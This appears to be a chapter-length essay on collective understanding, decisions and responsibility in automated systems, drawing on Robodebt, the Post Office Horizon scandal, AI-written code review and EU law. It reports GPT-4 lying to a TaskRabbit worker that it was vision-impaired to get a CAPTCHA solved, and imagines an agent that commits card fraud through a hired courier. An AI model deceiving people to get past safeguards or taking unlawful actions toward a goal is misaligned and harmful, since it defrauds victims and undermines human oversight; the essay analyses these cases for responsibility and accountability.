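The delegates in the stadium didn't know that they were translating, so they lacked the shared goal that Boyd requires. Ludwig's principle implies that they didn't translate the sentence together. He imagines university planners who arrange a campus so that walkers wear the shortest paths, and says that the planners, not the walkers, have solved the problem. By the same reasoning, Zarubin translated the sentence, using the delegates to do it. A single sentence is also very weak evidence of ability. If the stadium could answer any question about the text, it would be more like the Expert Planet, and Delarivière would have reason to say that it understood.

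The ship's navigation team clearly does what no member could do alone. It is much less clear that the team understands anything that no member understands, because its senior members can probably explain the whole procedure. Bazerman's remark that nobody is aware of everything concerns what is happening at a given moment. A navigator can understand how bearings give a position without knowing what depth another sailor has just measured. On Delarivière's view, the answer is only "perhaps", because listing who does which job easily explains much of the team's behaviour.

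The firm's employees know their goal and depend on one another, as Boyd's mechanics do. But they depend on one another to carry out the plan, not to work out why it is a good one. The reasons may not be anywhere in the firm, or they may be in an explanation that the AI system wrote and nobody has read. Khalifa and Goldberg compare automated analyses to a thermometer that posts its readings on a website. The laboratory team doesn't know the temperature until somebody looks, though it could easily find out. Even reading the explanation might not be enough for the employees to understand why the plan is good. Malfatti argues that people can't use a theory or model to understand something unless they understand the theory or model itself.

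If the AI system counts as a member of the firm and every answer about the plan comes from it, then saying that the firm understands the plan only means that the AI system understands it. Whether it does depends on the disputed question of whether language models can understand anything, not on how the employees work together.

### Questions, overlap and repair

One way to compare these groups is by how they handle mistakes. Suppose a sailor on the Palau reads a bearing of 157° as 175°. The lines on the chart no longer meet in a small triangle, so the plotter can ask him to check. A senior colleague who has done the sailor's job may guess that he swapped two digits. The team can correct the error in seconds because its members can question one another, their knowledge overlaps, and the chart shows that something is wrong.

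The delegates had nothing comparable. Each could have asked a neighbour what his rule was, but the answer would not have revealed a mistake in the translation. Their shared knowledge of addition and binary numbers had nothing to do with Portuguese.

The firm is in between. A driver who finds the warehouse locked at five can phone the manager, and they can agree on seven instead. But neither knows whether the later start will ruin the plan, because they don't know the reason for starting at five. They can fix a step themselves, but they have to ask the AI system how the fix affects the rest of the plan.

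Boyd's example of the repair shops may undervalue checking. His good mechanics take one another's work for granted, while the bad ones recheck everything. Rechecking everything is slow, but a group whose members never check can work together smoothly and still pass on a mistake. In the navigation team, members rely on one another but are also supervised.

Hutchins ran computer simulations of communicating groups and found that more communication was not always better. One possible reason is that members who hear the first guess straight away may adopt it before looking at the evidence themselves.

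The furniture firm could become more like the ship without every employee having to master the plan. The buyer could ask the AI system why it called for more folding chairs, compare its answer with last year's sales, and explain the result to the warehouse manager. If the system had based the order on a forecast of a hot June and the forecast changed, either the buyer or the manager could suggest a smaller order.

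## Decisions made with no one who understands them

When the owner of the garden-furniture firm tells her staff to follow the AI system's plan, she makes a decision, even though nobody at the firm can say why the plan is good. People decide when they settle on one of several options they believe are open to them. They can do this for poor reasons or for none, such as when they toss a coin to choose a restaurant. A decision therefore doesn't require understanding, but it seems to require someone who notices that there is a choice.

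The complaint that nobody understood a decision can describe four quite different situations. In one of them, it is doubtful that anybody decided anything.

### Who understands and who can act

People may understand each part of a process without anyone understanding the whole. Suppose one analyst at a bank writes a rule that requires twelve months of steady pay, another writes a rule that discounts income from short contracts, and a lawyer adds one that rejects applicants with unexplained gaps in their earnings. Each can defend her own rule, but none of them foresaw that together the rules would exclude nearly every fruit picker and ski instructor who applies. The bank chose to use all three rules, so each refusal is the bank's decision, but it did not decide to exclude seasonal workers. If somebody points out the effect and the managers leave the rules alone, they will have decided to exclude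 those workers.

The owner of the furniture firm knows that her aim is profit, but she doesn't know the reasons for this plan. A patient who accepts a surgeon's advice is in much the same position. The decision is still the owner's, because she could have turned the plan down. If the system's earlier plans worked, she can also give at least one reason for accepting this one. Without such a record she is gambling, but the decision to gamble is still hers.

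Someone may also understand what is wrong but have no power to change it. For example, a benefits officer may see that a debt is false but lack permission to cancel it. The decision to demand the money belongs to the people who set the rule and could withdraw it. The officer's understanding matters only if those people listen to her or if she can refuse to send the demand.

Finally, people may not notice that there was anything to decide. In *The Decision No One Authored*, an essay that has not been peer reviewed, Walton (2026) imagines a recruiter who works from a ranked shortlist. An AI system produced the list after learning from the firm's past hiring records to predict which applicants would become "high performers". The recruiter can override any ranking, and the firm can name her as the person who signed. But she never considers what makes someone a high performer, and treats that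 question as settled before she receives the list.

The recruiter does decide whom to interview. Walton says that nobody authored the firm's definition of merit in a way that makes them answerable for it. That may be too strong, since somebody must have chosen the records and the label, but that person may have thought of the choice as a technical setting. If nobody saw a choice between different ideas of merit, it is a stretch to say that anybody decided between them.

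The same thing can happen gradually. Walton cites the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up after launch in 1986. On earlier flights a component had performed outside its tested limits, and people at NASA took each safe return as evidence that the limits were safe to cross. They deliberately approved every launch, but they never considered whether to give up the limits.

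Asking who makes the final decision can hide earlier choices that affect it. In *Does the human still make the decision?*, the blogger benjosaur, who builds AI tools for a government, gives the example of software that sorts the public's responses to a consultation into themes. Officials still choose the policy, but the themes affect which policies look reasonable to them. Human staff who sorted the responses would also influence the outcome, and they would disagree with one another. To find out how much the sorting matters, an official could have it done twice, with two defensible sets of themes, and see whether she would choose the same policy both times.

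### A result that every voter rejects

Even people who understand every step of a process can produce a result that none of them accepts. Suppose three hospital managers are deciding whether to buy a program that schedules operations. They agree to buy it only if it is safe, affordable and lawful, and to decide by majority vote whether it meets each condition.

| | Safe? | Affordable? | Lawful? | All three? |
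|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cora | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Three managers on a committee vote separately on whether a program is safe, affordable and lawful. Each manager rejects a different condition, so each condition passes by two votes to one. The committee therefore adopts the claim that the program meets all three conditions, and buys it, although every manager thinks that claim is false.

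Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. If the managers voted directly on whether all three conditions hold, they would unanimously say no and avoid the purchase. But then they could not give the supplier an agreed reason, because for each condition, a majority thinks the program meets it. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no voting rule can treat all voters alike, treat all claims alike and give a complete and consistent set of answers for every pattern of opinions.

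A result that everyone rejects can still be right. Suppose each manager judges each condition correctly 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A majority of the three is then right about each condition 89.6 per cent of the time. If the program meets all three conditions, voting on them one by one approves it 72 per cent of the time (0.896³), and a direct vote approves it 52 per cent of the time. If the program fails exactly one condition, voting one by one wrongly approves it about 8 per cent of the time, and a direct vote about 4.5 per cent. The better method depends on whether missing a good program or buying a bad one would harm the hospital more.

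The purchase is the committee's decision, because the managers agreed on the rule that produced it. They would probably notice the odd result if they compared their votes. But if each filled in a form and a spreadsheet added up the votes and placed the order, they might not find out until the program arrived.

### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, by contrast, several people understood early on what was wrong. The scheme began in 2015 and used software to claim back supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), examined how it started and why it lasted four years.

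*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a law blog's extract from the inquiry's report, describes how Australia's Department of Human Services checked incomes before Robodebt. Each year, officers took about 20,000 cases in which a person's declared income differed most suspiciously from the tax office's figures. They checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked employers for details. Robodebt was to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, almost entirely online. If people did not answer the department's letter or could not explain the difference, the software spread the pay their employer had reported evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year. It did the same if they confirmed that the total was correct, and nobody warned them that it would.

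Suppose a woman earned $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, when she claimed benefit and truthfully reported no income. Suppose too, for simplicity, that the benefit was $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above $200. She was entitled to the full $600 in each fortnight without work, so she owes nothing. But averaging spreads her $26,000 over all 26 fortnights, at $1,000 each. That income would reduce her benefit by $400 a fortnight, so the software calculates an overpayment of $400 for each of the 13 fortnights when she claimed, or $5,200. The scheme also added a 10 per cent penalty to such debts, which brings the total to $5,720.

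A neighbour who earned $1,000 every fortnight and hid it would have the same yearly total but a real debt, so nobody could tell from that total alone which woman owed money. A mismatch between the tax office's figures and a person's own declaration was a good reason to investigate, as officers had done before, but it did not prove a debt. The law also based benefits on people's actual income each fortnight, so that they would get help when they had little or none.

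Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, raised this problem in late 2014, advising that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 officials told two ministers that the plan would need new legislation. By 3 March the proposal for Cabinet said that no new legislation would be needed, and did not mention averaging. A Cabinet committee approved it later that month.

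The department then ran trials, in which only about 40 per cent of people made contact. *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, published by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia, quotes the inquiry's conclusion that 60 per cent of the planned reviews could therefore be expected to produce probably inaccurate debts. The department went ahead and left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online. By 27 January 2017 it had used averaged income to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those in the online scheme.

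That month a benefits worker told a journalist about the errors. According to a summary of the complaint, officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already supplied. The responsible minister dictated a reply in less than 15 minutes, but it did not address the incorrect debts. Outsiders also saw the fault. Peter Whiteford, a professor, warned about averaging in 2017, and is quoted in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* as remembering that he thought "they can't possibly have done that".

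The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the 2015 submission to Cabinet. It found no corrupt conduct by the four other people the inquiry had referred to it. The scheme continued until shortly after September 2019, when the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. The government repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

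Some people did understand Robodebt. Its central fault takes a few lines of arithmetic to explain, and the lawyers had seen it before the scheme began. Officers who recognised false debts often could not correct them. Cabinet ministers who had read only the submission knew the aim but not the method. The people who received the demands knew least, because the notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debts. The software raised most debts without an official looking at the case, which was possible only because people in government had decided to treat a failure to reply as proof of a debt.

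A clearer explanation of the software might have helped the people who received the demands, their advocates and the Ombudsman, though it would not have told the lawyers anything new. The Royal Commission recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language, publish the rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine, and give people a clear way to seek a review. It also wanted better ways for front-line staff to report problems. Publishing the rules would have worked well for Robodebt, because anyone who saw the averaging rule could have tested it on a seasonal worker's income. Publishing a neural network would reveal much less, because nobody can read its learned numbers as rules.

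### More code than people can read

Robodebt's planners wanted as little human involvement as possible. Many software companies still ask a reviewer to approve each code change, but AI systems now write changes faster than reviewers can read them.

Programmers propose a change by opening a *pull request*, which colleagues can discuss, correct and then merge into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Ten months later the number had roughly doubled, and the company was labelling about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored.

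The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share that people commented on fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the share that a person approved without commenting stayed near 50 per cent.

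Human effort increased, which these percentages don't show. If all the comparisons start from the same point, there were 310 pull requests after the rise for every 100 before it. The number with a written human comment grew from 39 to about 65, but the number that no other person reviewed grew from 11 to about 99. The median length of a pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

He and colleagues did not find a sudden drop in quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the week or two after merging AI-written code. But both measures are crude, because they miss undiscovered defects and code that works today but will be hard to change next year. The study also covered a single company with generous access to AI tools, so other companies may not see the same pattern.

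Studies of open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, give a more mixed picture. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that people closed most pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI tool without an explicit review. Surprisingly, those from contributors with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, though such contributors would seem to need more checking.

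*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the contributor reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. For those that did, the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, so it may reflect who uses AI more than how people treat its code. Among heavily automated contributors, whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such tools were in use, and later fell below 30 per cent.

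When people do review AI-written code, they may put more effort into it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. AI-written code can therefore get less review overall and still take reviewers more time for each change they discuss.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, expect the problem to get worse. An AI agent working on a long task may ask its user for permission so often that she stops paying attention to what she is approving, which they call "approval fatigue". She also has to keep track of the agent's plan, its choice of tools and its reports, which can be wrong. Experienced programmers cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan. Mitchell and colleagues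 suggest adding deliberate pauses at important points and rotating the people who do the checking. Their position paper draws on other people's research, so it doesn't show how well these measures would work with current agents.

A reviewer who approves code without comment may have read every line and found nothing wrong. If she didn't read it, she still decided to trust the process that produced it. That can be reasonable when the process has a good record and a mistake would be easy to undo. But by the formula for what a reviewer adds, someone who approves everything leaves the error rate unchanged. A colleague who sees her approval may also assume that a person has examined the code, and so not examine it either.

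### What European law counts as a decision

Some laws try to keep people involved in important decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. Where a firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give her view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

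The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole, since a firm could have an employee sign each result. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a related problem. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the loan decisions.

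According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice held that where a lender relies so heavily on a score, the agency's calculation of the score is itself a decision under Article 22. Otherwise the woman might get an explanation from neither company, because SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing and the lender generally wouldn't have the information.

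The Court thus identified the decision by its effect on the applicant, whereas we ordinarily call something a decision only if someone saw a choice and made it. The Court's approach suits the law's purpose, because a firm could otherwise avoid its duties by separating the people who understand the calculation from those who act on it. The Court did not say how often a lender has to follow a score before the score counts as the decision. The case involved two separate companies, but similar reasoning might apply to an employee who signs whatever the software proposes. Frequent agreement alone would be weak evidence that she was leaving the decision to the software, because she would also agree almost every time with a system that was almost always right, so the test is how she deals with the cases it gets wrong.

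Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the rules, overseers should be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the output, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, and override or reverse it. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date is for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts.

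Mitchell and colleagues object that such frameworks contain little about whether overseers can realistically do all this each time they decide. A reviewer may have a clear screen, good training and an override button, but still have 300 cases to get through in one morning. An employer could test her oversight by slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many she caught.

### Results people can check without understanding them

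Reviewers have an easier task when a result is simple to check. If a computer factors 8,051 into 83 × 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers to confirm the result without knowing how the computer found them. People can now check some very long mathematical arguments in a similar way.

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by reducing the infinitely many possible maps to nearly two thousand arrangements of regions, which a computer then checked. No one could do all that checking by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians who accepted the theorem were relying partly on an experiment, namely running a computer program.

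In 2005 Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner reduced that worry by completing a version that a *proof checker* could verify. A proof checker is a program that accepts each line of a proof only if it is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule. For example, if one line is "if P then Q" and another is "P", the next line may be "Q". A person could apply these rules by hand without knowing what the theorem was about, as the delegates in Dneprov's stadium applied theirs. The core of a checker can be small enough for experts to examine closely, and mathematicians can use the same core for thousands of proofs.

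A proof checker lets mathematicians accept a result before anyone has understood the argument for it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs for the checker Lean, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. When Lean has checked a proof, a mathematician has very good evidence that the formal statement follows from the axioms, whoever or whatever wrote the proof. She may still want to study it, because understanding a proof can suggest how to solve other problems.

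She does have to understand the statement. If somebody defines "map" carelessly, so that no map has more than four regions, the checker will accept a very short proof that four colours are always enough. The proof is correct, but it does not prove the four-colour theorem. A person has to compare the formal definitions with what mathematicians mean by the words.

The same gap between a statement and its intended meaning is much wider in public policy. An engineer could have proved that Robodebt's software correctly divided every income evenly among the fortnights, and a checker would have accepted the proof. Trying to prove that the software calculated debts as the law defined them would have been more useful. For the woman who worked for half the year, that proof would have needed the assumption that she earned the same amount every fortnight, which anyone who knew about casual work could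 have rejected. But the department's lawyers had found the same flaw without a checker, and the scheme went ahead anyway.

A checker also couldn't have settled whether the government should pursue old debts at all when so many of its demands would be false. Suppose 60 of every 100 demands are false and 40 true. An official who thinks a false demand does half as much harm as a true one does good will want to send them, since 40 − 30 is 10. A colleague who thinks the harm and the good are equal will not, since 40 − 60 is −20. A checker can confirm both subtractions, but the officials still have to decide how much harm a false demand does.

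## Who is responsible for the result

If the government demands money from a woman who doesn't owe it, she may want somebody to admit doing wrong, somebody to repay her and somebody to tell her how it happened. These could be three different people. To *blame* someone is to hold that they acted badly and deserve criticism for it. *Liability* is a legal duty to pay for a harm or accept a penalty, and it doesn't always require fault. If a driver carelessly causes an accident at work, his employer usually has to pay for the damage, even if the employer chose and trained him well. A *duty to explain* falls on whoever can find out what happened, so a new head of department may have to explain her predecessor's mistakes.

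Blame is the hardest of these to assign when nobody understood the whole process. Philosophers usually require that the person had enough control over what happened, and that she knew what she was doing or could have foreseen the result. Köhler (2020) explains in *Instrumental Robots* that people who think AI creates a new problem of responsibility argue that it prevents one of these conditions from being met.

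### A parcel locker and a stolen bank card

Suppose Dan tells an AI agent to make him some money. The agent orders a bank card in a pensioner's name and has the bank send it to a parcel locker. It pays Mia $15 through an online marketplace to collect an envelope from the locker and post it to another address. Whoever receives the card spends $9,000 of the pensioner's savings. A reviewer at the marketplace approved the listing, and another company designed the agent.

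Mia, the operator, controlled her own step, because she could have refused to do it. But she is not to blame, because she didn't know about the card and people collect envelopes for one another every day. She may still feel worse about the theft than a stranger would. The philosopher Bernard Williams called this feeling *agent-regret*, and his example was a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Mia may also have a duty to tell the police what she knows.

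The reviewer could have rejected the listing, but her responsibility depends on what she could have noticed. If she had ten seconds and saw only the text, she had no real chance of detecting the fraud, so her approval is a poor reason to blame her. She would bear some blame if she had time to check and didn't bother, or if she knew her checks were worthless and let other people rely on them.

The marketplace has much more control than either woman. Its managers decide how long reviewers spend on a listing and what clients must disclose. They can also see information that Mia and the reviewer can't, such as forty requests from one account to empty forty lockers. Even if no employee noticed the pattern, the managers could have had somebody look for it, and a company that earns a fee on every errand has good reason to expect that some clients will be criminals.

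The agent's designer could hardly have foreseen this particular envelope, but a designer can foresee that an agent with a vague goal and access to money may break the law. According to Köhler, designers must train a system well enough for its job, give users reasonable control over it, guard against the harms they can expect, and check that they have done all this. If the designer never tested what the agent does when asked to make money, she can't excuse herself by saying that the fraud surprised her.

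### When ignorance is no excuse

Suppose the listing also tells Mia to say that she is the pensioner's niece if anyone asks. She still doesn't know about the card, but she has reason to be suspicious and could easily decline. A person who could and should have found out what she was doing may still be to blame for the result.

How far someone should look into a task she is carrying out depends on the warning signs, how bad the harm could be and how much effort it would take to check. Without such a limit, couriers would have to investigate every parcel.

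An operator can also ask the right question and get a false answer. Calderonio's *The Start Button Problem* (2025) describes a 2023 test in which GPT-4 asked a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot. The model, which the testers had nudged along, replied that it was a person with a vision impairment, and he solved the puzzle. The worker had made a sensible effort to find out, so he has a better excuse than somebody who never asked.

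The philosopher Holly Smith discussed a harder case in 1983. A doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen and blinds it. He doesn't know the danger because he hasn't read the journal article that reported it. Smith separates his failure to read the article from his mistake at the bedside, where he was doing what he thought best. He is to blame for not keeping up. Philosophers disagree about whether he is also to blame for the blindness, since his failure to read the article would not have led to it if the article had been about something else.

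Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman set a stricter test. They hold that ignorance is blameworthy only if it results from something the person did while knowing it was wrong. On this view, the doctor is to blame if he skipped the journal knowing that he shouldn't, but not if he forgot to read it. This seems too generous, since it would excuse many people who neglect a duty without realizing it at the time. We blame a father who forgets to collect his child from school, even if he didn't notice he was forgetting.

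Other people deliberately avoid knowing. If Dan tells the agent to make money and says he doesn't want to hear how, he has probably guessed that the answer could be unpleasant. Lawyers call this *wilful blindness*, and criminal courts in several countries treat it much like knowledge. Otherwise anyone could avoid blame by asking an agent for results and never reading its reports.

### The Post Office and Horizon

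The British Post Office began installing a Fujitsu accounting system called Horizon in about September 1999. Postmasters ran many of its branches under contract, and Horizon calculated how much money each branch should have.

Suppose a customer pays in £2,000 and a fault makes Horizon record the deposit twice. The branch should now hold £4,000 according to Horizon, but the postmaster counts £2,000, so the accounts show a loss of £2,000 although nobody has taken anything. She can recount the cash and print a list of transactions, but she can't examine the program or Fujitsu's records, so she may never find out why the figures differ.

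According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Introduction* (2025), some Fujitsu employees knew before the installation began that Horizon could show losses that had not happened. Postmasters started complaining almost at once. The inquiry found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, "knew or, at the very least, should have known" that the first version, in use until 2010, could make such errors. Employees of both Fujitsu and the Post Office knew that the second version made them too.

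In practice, the Post Office treated Horizon's data as always accurate. Between 2000 and the autumn of 2013, it prosecuted postmasters and other branch workers in England and Wales for theft, fraud or false accounting, using the data as evidence that money was missing. It also held postmasters liable under their contracts for apparent losses. About 1,000 people faced prosecution and only 50 to 60 of them were not convicted, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*. BBC's *Post Office scandal had 'disastrous' impact on victims* reports the inquiry's finding that more than 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

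The law made it harder for the postmasters to defend themselves. From 2000, criminal courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. A postmaster who could not inspect Horizon had little chance of finding that evidence. The duty to explain in effect fell on the wrong person, because the Post Office expected her to account for a figure that only Fujitsu could have traced.

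About 555 postmasters eventually sued. In two High Court judgments, Fraser (2019) accepted their main arguments, and a law passed in 2024 has quashed 611 convictions (The Justice Gap, *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system*, 2026).

The postmasters met neither condition of responsibility. They controlled their tills but not the records that showed the losses, and they had no way to know what had gone wrong. The inquiry's phrase "should have known" describes culpable ignorance. A Post Office manager who had heard years of similar complaints could have asked Fujitsu for an answer, and had a strong reason to ask because innocent people might be going to prison.

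That finding covers a group of employees whom the introduction doesn't name. Findings about individuals are taking longer because Williams, the retired judge who chairs the inquiry, must send a warning to everyone he intends to criticise and consider their replies before he publishes the other five volumes (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). The police have identified 53 people of interest and interviewed 13 of them under caution, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*. They aim to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, but say they need almost twice as many investigators to do so.

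The postmasters are being compensated before anyone has decided which individuals to blame, and mostly by taxpayers, who did nothing wrong. By 31 January 2026 the three official schemes had paid claimants about £1.44 billion. Fujitsu accepts that it has a "moral obligation" to contribute, but The Justice Gap notes that it had not yet paid anything.

### How blame gets lost or lands on the wrong person

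The Post Office's chair said in *We apologise unreservedly* that "lots of people made choices over two decades". When so many officials contribute to what an organisation does, it is hard to say who is responsible for the outcome. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the *problem of many hands* in 1980.

Thompson wanted to judge each official by what that official did and knew. He rejected blaming whoever is in charge, who may have had no way to know, and blaming everybody, which treats an employee who reported a fault like one who hid it. Judging people this way takes a lot of work, as the length of the Horizon inquiry shows. But it avoids the mistake of thinking that blame shrinks when more people share it, since three people who knowingly sign a false statement have each lied.

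The problem is worse when each person has only part of the knowledge. An engineer may know about a fault but not that prosecutors are relying on the data, and the prosecutors may not know about the fault. Neither has knowingly helped to convict an innocent person. It then matters whose job it was, if anyone's, to bring the two facts together.

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem, that of machines that learn from experience and so behave in ways their makers never specified. In the passage that Calderonio quotes, Matthias argues that sometimes "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. He called this a *responsibility gap*. Horizon is a poor example of one, because it was ordinary software and people knew about its faults.

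Dan's agent might be a better example. Suppose Dan expected it to sell his old furniture, and the designer had tested it carefully and never seen it break the law. If a human assistant had ordered the bank card, we would blame the assistant. The card does as much harm when the agent orders it, but the agent probably can't deserve blame, and neither Dan nor the designer seems to have done anything wrong.

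People can also take the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled, even though they deserve little of it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, but here the person absorbs the damage and protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the pilots of Air France Flight 447, who had to take over suddenly when the autopilot disconnected.

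The postmasters are an extreme case because most of them took the blame for losses that never occurred. Elish's pilots, by contrast, did make mistakes, though in conditions that made mistakes likely.

The person closest to an automated process is sometimes at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber. She had neglected the one task she was there to do. But Uber had given her a dull job in which attention is bound to lapse, so it is fair to ask why only she faced a criminal charge.

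### Are AI systems only instruments?

Köhler denies that systems like Dan's agent create a responsibility gap. He accepts that they can act and decide in a limited sense, but compares them to police dogs, which can do the same. People have used animals as instruments for thousands of years and know roughly who must do what. The trainer has to prepare the dog properly and warn its handler of the risks, and the handler has to keep it away from bystanders. If the dog bites a bystander, we ask whether either of them failed in these duties. We don't think the dog's decision to bite creates a responsibility gap. Köhler thinks designers and users of AI have more control than trainers and handlers, and therefore stricter duties.

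He also addresses cases where nobody could foresee what a system would do. If the system is impossible to predict and could hurt someone, using it is reckless, and the designer or user is to blame for taking that risk. If it is reliable but a small risk remains, blame depends on how large the risk was, how bad the harm could be and whether everyone took proper care. If they did, the harm was an accident and nobody is to blame, as when a well-trained dog bites without warning.

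This resolves much of the puzzle, because it doesn't require every harm to have a culprit. It also gives a plausible answer in the case where Dan expected his furniture to be sold. Either he or the designer took too great a risk by giving an agent such a vague goal, or the pensioner suffered an accident. But people have far more experience with dogs than with AI agents, and there is no settled standard of care for someone who lets an agent hire strangers. Dan might reasonably rely on the designer's tests while the designer relies on Dan to supervise. Even if it was an accident, the pensioner is still missing $9,000, and the law has to decide who bears the loss.

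If Dan did order the fraud, the agent was his instrument and, in a way, so was Mia. English law has long recognised the *innocent agent*, someone who unknowingly carries out another person's crime. In an 1840 case, a mother gave a nurse poison for her baby and said it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby didn't need it and put it aside, but the nurse's five-year-old found it and gave it to the baby, who died. The court treated the mother as the murderer, although she hadn't planned for the child to give the poison.

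Dan likewise couldn't escape responsibility by saying he had never heard of Mia. But unlike a dog or a program, Mia can understand a reason to refuse. If she agreed to pose as the pensioner's niece, she may share the blame, though Dan would be no less guilty.

### The Start Button argument

Calderonio reaches a similar conclusion by asking whether a machine will do anything before somebody starts it. He imagines a fully automated car factory in which a person presses a button at the start of each cycle. One day the robots find that a part is missing, make a substitute from other parts and build a car that nobody designed. He argues that the robots did not decide to do this, because they were carrying out a program that allowed for adaptation and could not have refused to start.

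One objection is that people also respond to outside triggers. Calderonio replies that a person whose alarm goes off can choose to stay in bed, whereas the factory has to run. He applies the argument to a commander who activates an autonomous weapon that then kills the wrong person. The commander is responsible because he could have left the weapon off and could foresee that it might make mistakes. Calderonio concludes that whoever presses the button "assumes full responsibility for the system's output".

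The argument identifies a choice that people may overlook when a system runs by itself for a long time. But starting a process isn't enough to make someone blameworthy for its result. Every branch had to use Horizon before it could show a false loss, and that doesn't make the postmasters responsible for the losses. Calderonio could answer that the postmasters didn't know about the faults, while the commander knows that weapons make mistakes. In that case the difference is what each person knew, and pressing the button adds little to the usual two conditions for responsibility.

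The same difficulty arises with Mia. In the original story, the argument leads to the right conclusion, that Dan is responsible because he started the agent. But suppose the agent had paid Mia to switch on a laptop in a rented office, and the laptop had then ordered the card. She would have pressed a start button while knowing no more than she does in the original story.

Assigning "full" responsibility to the person who starts a system also leaves too little for a designer who conceals a fault. And it may become harder to tell when a person started a process. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that people still set most of the goals of AI agents, but that the idea of agency doesn't require this. An agent may already run on a schedule or start other agents, so that a person's last deliberate choice comes months before the harm. Calderonio is inclined to hold that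 person responsible even then, though he admits that this responsibility doesn't fit easily into the usual categories of intent, fault and causation.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats began to call for "meaningful human control" in debates about autonomous weapons. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the phrase more precisely, with two conditions. *Tracking* requires the whole system, including its human members, to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it. *Tracing* requires at least one person involved in its design or use to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

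A person who presses a button can lack this kind of control if she doesn't know what the button does. A system can also meet the conditions for it while nobody is watching. For example, a lift that stops when someone's arm blocks the door is responding to a reason its designers cared about.

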